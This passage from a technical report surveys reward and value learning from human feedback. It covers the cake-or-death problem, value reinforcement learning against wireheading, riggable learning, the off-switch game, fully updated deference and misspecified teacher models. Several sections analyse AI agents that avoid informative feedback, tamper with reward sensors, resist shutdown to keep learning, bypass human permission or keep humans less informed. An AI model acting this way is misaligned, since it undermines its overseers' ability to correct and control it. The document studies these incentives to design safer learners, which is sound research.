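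If the assistant includes the wording in its likelihood, it learns nothing from this question, because the teacher picks the coach with probability 0.9 under both candidates. If it keeps its usual likelihood, seeing the teacher pick the coach raises its probability that the teacher is a saver to 80%. If the assistant can predict this and can satisfy savers more easily, it has a reason to ask the leading question. It could then book cheap trips for a speed-lover and calculate that it was doing well.

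### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with an agent that assigns a 50% probability to each of two possibilities: that it should bake cakes for people, or that it should kill them. It can bake one cake or kill three people. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which is right.

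If the learner asks, it will bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time, and be right in both cases, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it should ask.

A badly built agent can get this wrong in two ways. One is to judge its later actions by its present beliefs. The cake it would bake after hearing "cake" then counts for 0.5, and the three deaths after hearing "death" for 1.5. Asking seems to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than the 1.5 for causing the deaths without asking, so the agent doesn't ask. A formula like Dewey's avoids this error because it uses the agent's later beliefs.

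The other error can occur even with such a formula. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its probabilities stay at 50% until it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1, because it will then have to bake a cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it stays ignorant and kills three people. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would even give up some utility to hear the answer.

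### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian agent that knows the answer will be "cake" already believes in cake. More generally, when a learner averages its posterior over the signals it expects, the result is its prior:

sum over signals s of P(s) × P(u | s) = sum over s of P(u and s) = P(u)

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. The choice between (5, 0) and (0, 6) in the previous section is an example. The probability of the speed-lover would become 0.640 with probability 0.512, or 0.041 with probability 0.488. The average is 0.348, the same as before the question.

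The leading question breaks the rule if the assistant keeps its usual likelihood. The assistant expects the answer to be the coach 90% of the time, so the saver's probability after the answer will average 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, up from 0.5 now. Because the assistant can predict that the question will raise this probability on average, it can choose to shift its beliefs by asking it.

Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics", which requires the average posterior of every utility function to equal its prior whatever the agent does. He then shows that an agent can meet this condition and still avoid a reliable source. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 each to a utility function that values cake and one that values death. It can make three of the easier option or one of the harder. Cake and death are equally likely to be the harder one, and the agent will find out which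 is harder before it acts. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is right. Asking has an expected utility of 1, since the agent will then make one of the harder option. Not asking has an expected utility of 1.5, since the agent will make three of the easier option, with a 0.5 probability that this is right. The agent therefore avoids the source, although asking would leave the average probability of each utility function at 0.5.

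To fix this, Armstrong requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong. A learner meets the condition if it has one joint prior over utility functions and facts, its actions cannot change the utility function or the facts, and it uses the same likelihood to predict feedback and to learn from it. The assistant with the leading question fails because it uses different likelihoods for predicting and learning.

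### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this mismatch as a test for manipulation. Wireheading means tampering with a reward signal to make it read high. The paper's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovers that it can set its reward sensor to show 1 permanently.

In their model, the agent takes an action a, which leads to a state s. A judge who knows the true utility function sends the utility of s as a reward. The sensor may change this number, and the agent sees only the result, r. The agent treats r as an error-free rating and eliminates every utility function that disagrees with it:

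P(u | s, r) = P(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The square bracket is 1 if u gives s the value r, and 0 otherwise. The agent has two separate beliefs about the reward:

- C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the value r.
- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r in state s, including the effects of any tampering.

If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, B(1 | s) is 1, but C(1 | s) may be small. The agent values an action by averaging over states, rewards and utility functions:

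V(a) = sum over s, r and u of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × P(u | s, r) × u(s)

An agent that simply maximises V is no better than a reward maximiser. After it sees r, every remaining utility function gives s the value r, so the average utility of s is r, and V(a) is therefore the expected reward.

For example, suppose the agent assigns probability 2/3 to ordinary chess, in which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Under the prior, the expected utility of losing is −1/3. But if the agent loses on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1, it observes a reward of 1, which rules out ordinary chess, and V is 1.

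**The constraint.** Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test because B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is 1/3. The leading question fails a similar test because the assistant expects the coach 90% of the time, but its usual likelihood and its prior give 50%. With these tests, the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering.

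**The theorem.** Under this constraint, the agent has no incentive to wirehead. The proof has four steps:

1. For an allowed action, the average posterior of u in state s is the sum over r of B(r | s) × P(u) × [u(s) = r] / C(r | s).
2. B and C are equal, so they cancel and leave P(u) × the sum over r of [u(s) = r].
3. Each utility function gives s exactly one value, so that sum is 1 and the average posterior is P(u).
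4. V(a) therefore reduces to the sum over s and u of B(s | a) × P(u) × u(s).

The last formula doesn't contain the reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing the sensor. It still learns, because the reward it observes changes the posterior.

Everitt and Hutter point out that over many steps, an agent using the last formula without the constraint would maximise a different average utility function after each reward. It would then try to stop itself from learning, much like the agent that judged its later actions by its present beliefs.

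The experiment used a model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was honest, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3. The agent considered ten utility functions and could move to any state. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent, under most settings, could choose only states with the honest sensor. The experiment met the theorem's assumptions because the researchers built the agent's reward predictions from a prior over utility functions and an exact description of each sensor. The results confirm the theorem in that case.

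The theorem covers only one action and one reward, and it needs a prior over utility functions that matches the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving this prior by solving linear equations for a few states where the sensor is known to be accurate, and two such states were enough in the experiment. They leave open what happens if the match is only approximate. A utility function that assigns high utility to high sensor readings is another problem, because it is consistent with every reward the agent sees, tampered or not.

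The constraint also allows some broken sensors. If the two chess utility functions had equal priors, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint, since each reading would still have a probability of one half. The agent would have no incentive to choose this sensor, but if it used the sensor, it would learn the wrong utility function.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that acts over several steps can have an incentive to reverse what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess agent whose colour depends on a coin flip. The agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the flip it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a Black win, so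 the choice doesn't change its average beliefs. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses the reversal.

They therefore distinguish two conditions. A learning process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does, and riggable otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only discovering something the environment already determines:

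P(R | history) = sum over environments m of P(R | m) × P(m | history)

Here P(R | m) does not depend on the agent's actions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess example shows that some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child can influence the process depends on what it believes about its parents:

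- If they always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each is equally likely to give either answer, independently, the process is unriggable but influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the answer, so the environment alone does not.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child is simply choosing a career.

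A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept one.

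Their remedy is to define the correct reward function by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise "the reward that would have been written if we had not turned you on", nothing it writes is evidence about what that reward is.

They compared the two designs in a small grid world where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each turn cost 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct career. The last two columns show the average true reward:

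| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Standard | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

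In the second row, the standard agent behaves like the agent that avoided hearing "cake". It can already predict what it would hear, but its reward function keeps half its weight on banker until it asks. The third row is weaker evidence, since the standard agent does worse there only because the designers decided that the mother's answer was correct.

The remedy requires designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also say a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to still be able to correct the agent therefore need it to accept correction for some other reason.

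### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about utility can supply such a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot is considering an action with an unknown utility U for a human. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human's off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

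If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. Waiting is worth strictly more than either option if U could be positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since the robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision.

Suppose the assistant wants to buy a non-refundable ticket, worth 3 if it suits the traveller and −5 if it doesn't. The last column assumes a traveller who follows the Bradley–Terry model with a beta of 1:

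| Chance that the ticket suits | Buy now | Wait, traveller never errs | Wait, traveller sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.92 | 2.97 | 2.83 |

If the purchase has a 70% chance of being good, the assistant should wait for either traveller's decision. At 99%, it should buy without waiting for the traveller who makes mistakes, because that traveller is more likely to reject a good purchase than to stop a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

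If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how fast the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions did not depend on U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot must estimate the human's utilities from signals. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain.

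In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI (Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation) to CHAI (Stuart Russell's research group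 at Berkeley).

In Arbital's example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions. It starts to act on the first, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that the second or the third must be right. Suppose its best compromise between the two remaining functions would score 4 out of 10 under each, while people left to themselves would achieve 6 under whichever is correct. The AI would then rather be switched off than act on the compromise. But if it expects that it could avoid the switch, watch people until it knows which function is correct, and then score 9, it has a reason to resist.

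Making the true utility function impossible to learn doesn't help. The AI defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour depends on the true function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. If no observation could show which function is true, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions, just as if it had a single fixed goal.

Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that if the prior includes the true utility function and the likelihoods are right, a fully updated AI that refuses to shut down is correct by the humans' own standards. The objection then applies only if the prior or the model of the teacher is wrong. I think this logic is right, but people need an off switch most when the AI's model is wrong, so the reply gives up the switch's main benefit. A more modest reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and uncertainty could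 make AI systems safer until then. Designers could also let a system learn as much as possible before deployment, inspect what it has learned, and still leave it some uncertainty.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an off switch can fail when the learner's model is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a risky action yields 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one yields 1. The human knows which value the risky action will yield. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the learner believe that the risky action yields 2 or 54.

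A learner with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores an order to shut down, an outcome it values at 0. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The payoff is never more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the learner disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the average becomes negative again if the learner can find a route that avoids the point where the order works.

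Rewarding the learner for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large reward makes it switch itself off even when it has no error. A reward exactly equal to what it would have gained by continuing fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately, and a learner with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL, but doesn't construct one.

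### When the learner knows something the teacher doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

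| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the AI runs old code at once and waits only with new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy the AI sometimes runs code without asking the user, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

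Always waiting is an optimal policy if the human knows everything the AI knows, and never waiting is optimal if the AI knows everything the human knows. In cases between these two, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less often. Letting the AI send the human a limited number of messages can have the same effect, although always waiting becomes optimal again if the AI can send everything it has observed. These results cover one decision with free feedback. In this model, bypassing the human helps the human, so it is harmful only if the AI's beliefs or goals are wrong.

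An AI may also benefit from keeping the human less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that choose actions that give the human a less informative view of the situation. According to Garber and colleagues, one possible motive is that extra information can lead to worse decisions if the human doesn't take the AI's own choices into account, so an AI trying to help might withhold it.

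*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. Two of these are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise a single stream of reward under partial observability. If such agents can shut down or permanently replace their rewards with a very high constant, no reward function makes them meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every such environment. They have an incentive to replace their rewards because, like Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained agent, which fixes its sensor, they count whatever reward arrives as success.

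## Checking whether the teacher model and the candidates are wrong

Barnett and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the utility function's true feature weights as the learner asks more questions. They assume that teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the prior gives the true weights some probability, that the questions are random, and that the learner knows each teacher's beta, which must be positive and finite.

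The proof follows the odds between the true candidate and a rival. With each answer, the logarithm of those odds changes on average by

D = sum over answers s of P(s | true) × log[P(s | true) / P(s | rival)]

Each answer raises the log odds of the true candidate over another by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, so the odds keep growing as long as those predictions differ. For example, if a speed-lover repeatedly chooses between (3, 0) and (0, 3), the log odds over the middle candidate rise by an average of 0.28 per answer. After 20 answers, the odds have typically grown about 300-fold.

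If a rival predicts every signal exactly as the true candidate does, D is zero and more feedback doesn't help. If the true utility function is missing from the candidates, or the model of the teacher is wrong, the proof doesn't apply.

### Candidates that predict the same signals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function have no effect on each kind of signal, even with unlimited data. The main changes are:

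- **Shaping** adds a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving. Formally, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.
- **Scaling** multiplies all rewards by a positive number.
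- **Masking** changes the rewards of steps that can't happen, or that nobody can reach from the starting states.

| Signal, in unlimited supply | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with a known beta | Shaping, redistribution, masking of unreachable steps |
| Exact total reward of each full course of action | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, masking of unreachable steps |
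| Comparisons of full courses of action, known beta | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, masking of unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of any fragments of behaviour, known beta | Masking of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, masking of impossible steps, and in some environments more |
| Error-free choices between gambles over full courses of action | Scaling, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, masking of unreachable steps |

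Demonstrations can't reveal shaping because it changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and that change cancels when the teacher's action probabilities are normalised. Comparisons of fragments reveal more if the teacher makes mistakes, but Skalse and colleagues note that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in the teacher's choices.

These ambiguities often do no harm if the learner will act in the environment where it learned, because most of these signals are enough to find an optimal policy there. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a traveller ranks an express that arrives on time above a coach, and the coach above an express that arrives late. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 9 and 0. If the express is on time 70% of the time, its expected utility is 7 in both cases, which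 is better than the coach's 5 but worse than its 9.

The danger is greater when the environment changes. Suppose an express is on time 80% of the time, and the traveller's reward is 10 if it is on time and −10 if it is late, which averages 6. A candidate that assigns 5 to an on-time train and 10 to a late one also averages 6, so demonstrations can't distinguish it from the true reward. If engineering works then make the express late 80% of the time, the true average falls to −6, but the candidate's rises to 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistributing reward among an action's possible results in this way can give the learned reward any average wherever the chances of those results have changed. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next.

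Combining signals helps if they have different blind spots, but in a single environment most signals have similar ones. Demonstrations from several environments can rule out more candidates. For example, if the assistant also watched the traveller choose during the engineering works, it could rule out the wrong candidate.

### Separating values from irrationality

Watching people in more environments doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that is given exactly what a person would do in every situation, but not how rational the person is. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

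A traveller who always books the fastest trip might love speed and choose well. They might also hate speed and choose the worst trip for themselves, or have no preferences and book fast trips out of habit. The formulas in this report rule out the speed-hater who chooses badly by assuming that beta isn't negative. Without that assumption, a traveller with the opposite utility function and a beta of −1 would make every choice with the same probability as a speed-lover with a beta of 1. If the prior gave these two explanations equal probability, they would remain equally probable after any amount of feedback.

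A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as the Solomonoff prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails in two steps.

First, bad explanations are always among the simplest. Take any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour. A short extra piece of code can run them to get the behaviour, and then turn that behaviour into any of these:

- a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the rewards, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
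- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the second reward function reversed

Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation also takes little code. So in any reasonable programming language, the first three explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest one, and the reversed explanation is about as long as the sensible one.

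Second, they argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complex, because it has to include how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and within one person over time. Nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating values from mistakes.

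The first step is a proof, but the second is only a conjecture, and critics have disputed it. Perhaps the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to describe what they want and how they think, even if that description is complex. The first three explanations would then be slightly longer than the correct one, because they would have to contain it. Critics also say the argument would apply equally to science, where preferring simple theories works well even though a "law of physics" that just lists everything that ever happens also fits all observations.

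One reply is that physicists only need to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, but someone who could predict all of a person's behaviour would still have to decide which parts were mistakes. A second reply is that many explanations are probably about as long as the correct one, so the correct one would be the shortest only by luck.

The critics seem right that the paper doesn't show that simplicity favours a wrong answer. But a difference of a few bits between the reversed explanation and the correct one can decide how the learner acts. If the reversed explanation is five bits longer, the learner gives it odds of 1 to 32. Considering only these two explanations, the average reward function is then 0.94 times the true one, so the learner acts correctly. If the reversed explanation is five bits shorter, the learner does the opposite of what the person wants.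 The choice of programming language could decide which of these happens, and no feedback would correct the error.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider priors that penalise slow programs. These don't remove the problem, because a planner that ignores the rewards takes no longer to run than a program that produces the behaviour directly.

They conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions", assumptions about values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. One example is requiring beta to be positive. Another is assuming that people usually mean it when they say "I wish I exercised more". Without some such assumption, the learner can only treat that statement as more behaviour to explain. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share such assumptions.

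Examining the decision-maker's internal reasoning might also help. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want him to win and be betting because his confidence suggests he has a better hand. A learner that could read her reasoning might be able to tell which, provided it understood what each part of that reasoning referred to.

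### Learning with a wrong model

The designer's assumptions can still be wrong. If no candidate predicts the teacher perfectly, the formula for D shows that the average change in the log odds between two candidates is the difference between their divergences from the teacher's real behaviour. With enough varied and independent signals, the posterior therefore concentrates more and more on the candidate whose predictions are closest to that behaviour, just as it would if that candidate were true.

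Sometimes the learner picks the right candidate but is too confident. Suppose seven of ten answers favour the speed-lover and three favour the saver. If the assistant assumes that travellers give the answer that suits them 95% of the time, each answer changes the odds by a factor of 19. Three answers each way cancel, leaving four for the speed-lover, so the assistant moves from even odds to 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1. If travellers actually give the answer that suits them 70% of the time, the factor should be 7/3, and the odds should be about 30 to 1. The assistant then has a 3% chance of being wrong but calculates it as less than 0.001%.

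A wrong beta can also lead the assistant to the wrong candidate. Suppose a careless speed-lover has a beta of 0.3, but the assistant assumes 1. This traveller prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3) about 63% of the time. The assistant expects a speed-lover to prefer it 86% of the time and the middle candidate 50% of the time, and 50% is closer to 63%. After 100 answers, 63 of them for (3, 0), the odds are about 290,000 to 1 for the middle candidate over the speed-lover. The assistant will then choose (0, 6) over (5, 0), which gives the traveller 2.8 fewer units of utility.

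Mistakes about which options are available can be worse. In the example with the fast train, the slower train and the coach, scores run from 0 to 1 and beta is 3.85. Suppose the fast train is always sold out, but the assistant doesn't know this. Out of ten bookings, a speed-lover would take the slower train about seven times and the coach three times. If the assistant knew the fast train was sold out, these bookings would give odds of about 8 to 1 for the speed-lover. Instead, it learns nothing from the slower-train bookings, because it thinks both candidates would choose that train a third of the time. Each coach booking counts four to one for the saver, so the three together give odds of 64 to 1 for the saver. More bookings would make the assistant more certain of the wrong answer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors of this kind.

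### How much wrong models matter in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how errors in the model of the teacher affect a learner that keeps only the best-fitting reward function. They show that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, the inferred reward function can be far from the true one even if the model is arbitrarily close to the teacher's behavior in every state. They can construct such a teacher for any set of demonstrations. But this teacher differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, so real people are unlikely to behave this way.

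They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error of the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the model

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The result requires this curvature at all parameter values. Roughly, if raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. This condition is usually plausible, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

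They then bound the divergence for two common biases, but the bounds are loose. For example, with four actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for a teacher with false beliefs about the effects of actions is 800 times the error in those beliefs. So the theorems show that better models eventually help, but not how good a model has to be to help.

In experiments with simulated teachers, the inferred reward got worse gradually as the teacher's behaviour moved away from the teacher model. In grid worlds, the teachers underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine or were still learning to fly.

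The researchers also recorded ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers mixed more of this program into the learner's model, the reward error fell. This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, and they didn't test whether a posterior would have been overconfident.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) is less reassuring, because it found that always assuming a noisily rational teacher with a beta of 10 did far more damage than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large. If the learner instead knows what kind of irrationality a teacher has, that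 irrationality sometimes even helps it infer the reward.

A learner can also misjudge whether someone is trying to teach. In Milli and Dragan's example, a person walks on the pavement three times. A robot that takes the person literally then puts the odds that the grass is forbidden at 8 to 1, while a robot that expects deliberate teaching, with α = 2, puts them at 1,000 to 1. The second robot is far too confident if the person was only walking home, whereas the first is just too cautious if the person was teaching. This fits Milli and Dragan's proof that wrongly taking people literally is safer than wrongly assuming they are teaching.

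Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, tested a learner that assumes its teacher chooses helpful examples. At each step, a person saw ten arrows on a small map and picked the one that would teach the learner most about which squares were good. The learner used both the chosen arrow and the fact that the person had passed over the others. It learned significantly more than a learner that used only the chosen arrow, but less than when a program taught it exactly as it assumed.

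The advantage disappeared when the arrows came from a random teacher. Yuan and colleagues think this is because the learner read too much into the teacher's choices. In separate simulations where the teacher always picked the least helpful example, a learner that knew this still learned well, but an ordinary learner barely improved.

**Several signals at once.** Baur and colleagues tested whether correct signals can make up for a wrong model of one of them. For comparisons and demonstrations, the simulated teacher was noisier than the learner assumed. For ratings they added unexpected noise, and for stops they changed how readily the teacher intervened. The table shows how much of its normal performance the learner kept on two of the grid worlds from the earlier tests:

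| Signal with the wrong model | Cliff grid, this signal alone | Cliff grid, with all four signals | Sparse grid, this signal alone | Sparse grid, with all four signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 38% | 10% | 50% |
| Ratings | 72% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 100% | 22% | 90% |
| All four | | 43% | | 50% |

When learning from all four kinds of feedback, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance if the model of comparisons, ratings or stops was wrong. It kept only 38% to 50% if the model of demonstrations was wrong, about as much as when all four models were wrong. Because the training objective averages within each kind of feedback, the single demonstration on each grid may have counted as much as 64 comparisons, which would explain part of the loss. Each figure comes from ten runs, and many are uncertain by more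 than ten percentage points.

### Checking predictions

The most direct check is to hold back some signals and compare them with the learner's predictions. The assistant's model of the careless speed-lover would fail this check. An assistant that has settled on the middle candidate expects the traveller to pick (3, 0) about half the time. If the traveller picks it in 63 of 100 new answers, the chance of a count at least that high under the assistant's model is about 0.6%, so something is wrong with the model. The assistant may have the wrong beta, or it may have left out the right candidate, and this check doesn't show which.

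A learner can also monitor surprise as signals arrive. The surprise of a signal is −log₂ P(signal) bits, where P(signal) is the probability the learner gave it beforehand. At an assumed reliability of 95%, an answer that fits the traveller's utility function has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a mistake has 4.3, so the expected total for ten answers is 2.9 bits. Even if the speed-lover is the right candidate, the ten answers include three mistakes and total 13.5 bits. At 95% reliability, the chance of three or more mistakes in ten answers is about 1%.

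Comparing the surprise with its expected value is essential because a long demonstration has a tiny probability under any model, so a low probability alone is not a sign of a problem.

Designers can test the learner before anyone uses it by simulating teachers who break its assumptions. Simulated travellers could be careless, in a hurry or unable to book the fast train. The designer then counts how often the assistant makes a bad booking. Hong et al. and Baur et al. ran such tests. The tests show which errors affect decisions, but only among the errors the designer thought of.

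The teacher can help with checking too, if the learner shows what it predicts. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot learned how to sort objects into bins. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the robot looked towards the bin it predicted they would use, and moved its gaze faster when it was more confident.

Some simulated learners could never learn the task because they lacked a feature they needed. Without feedback, simulated teachers greatly overestimated how much these learners knew. The more sophisticated teachers estimated it almost perfectly when they received feedback, and could work out which feature was missing. They had an advantage over real people because the possibilities they considered included the correct description of the learner. In studies with people, feedback could improve teachers' estimates of what the learner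 understood, but some people misread the robot's gaze unless the researchers had told them what it meant.

None of these checks can detect the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A learner that has the teacher's values backwards and also thinks the teacher always chooses badly will predict every signal correctly.

### Making the update more robust

**Inferring beta.** The learner can infer the teacher's reliability along with the utility function. Baur and colleagues note that their method can infer beta, the cutpoints and the parameters for stops in this way. Suppose the assistant considers every reliability from 50% to 100% equally likely. The ten answers then give odds of about 8 to 1 for the speed-lover, instead of 130,000 to 1. These odds are even lower than the 30 to 1 for a known reliability of 70%, because the assistant also allows for less reliable travellers. If the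 range went from 0% to 100%, the odds would stay even, because a saver who usually answers wrongly would explain the answers as well as a speed-lover who usually answers correctly.

Inferring beta corrects for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones. It can't tell the assistant that the fast train has sold out.

**Tempering.** Another remedy makes every signal count for less by raising its likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

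P(u | s) is proportional to P(u) × P(s | u)^η

With η = 0.29, the ten answers give odds of 30 to 1 even if the assistant assumes 95% reliability. But tempering shrinks all the log-likelihoods by the same factor, so it doesn't change which candidate explains the feedback best. For the careless speed-lover, it reduces the odds for the middle candidate from 290,000 to 1 to about 40 to 1, and more answers would raise them again. Assuming the correct beta of 0.3 would instead make the speed-lover the best explanation. Tempering therefore helps against overconfidence, including from signals that repeat each other, but it doesn't correct a wrong model.

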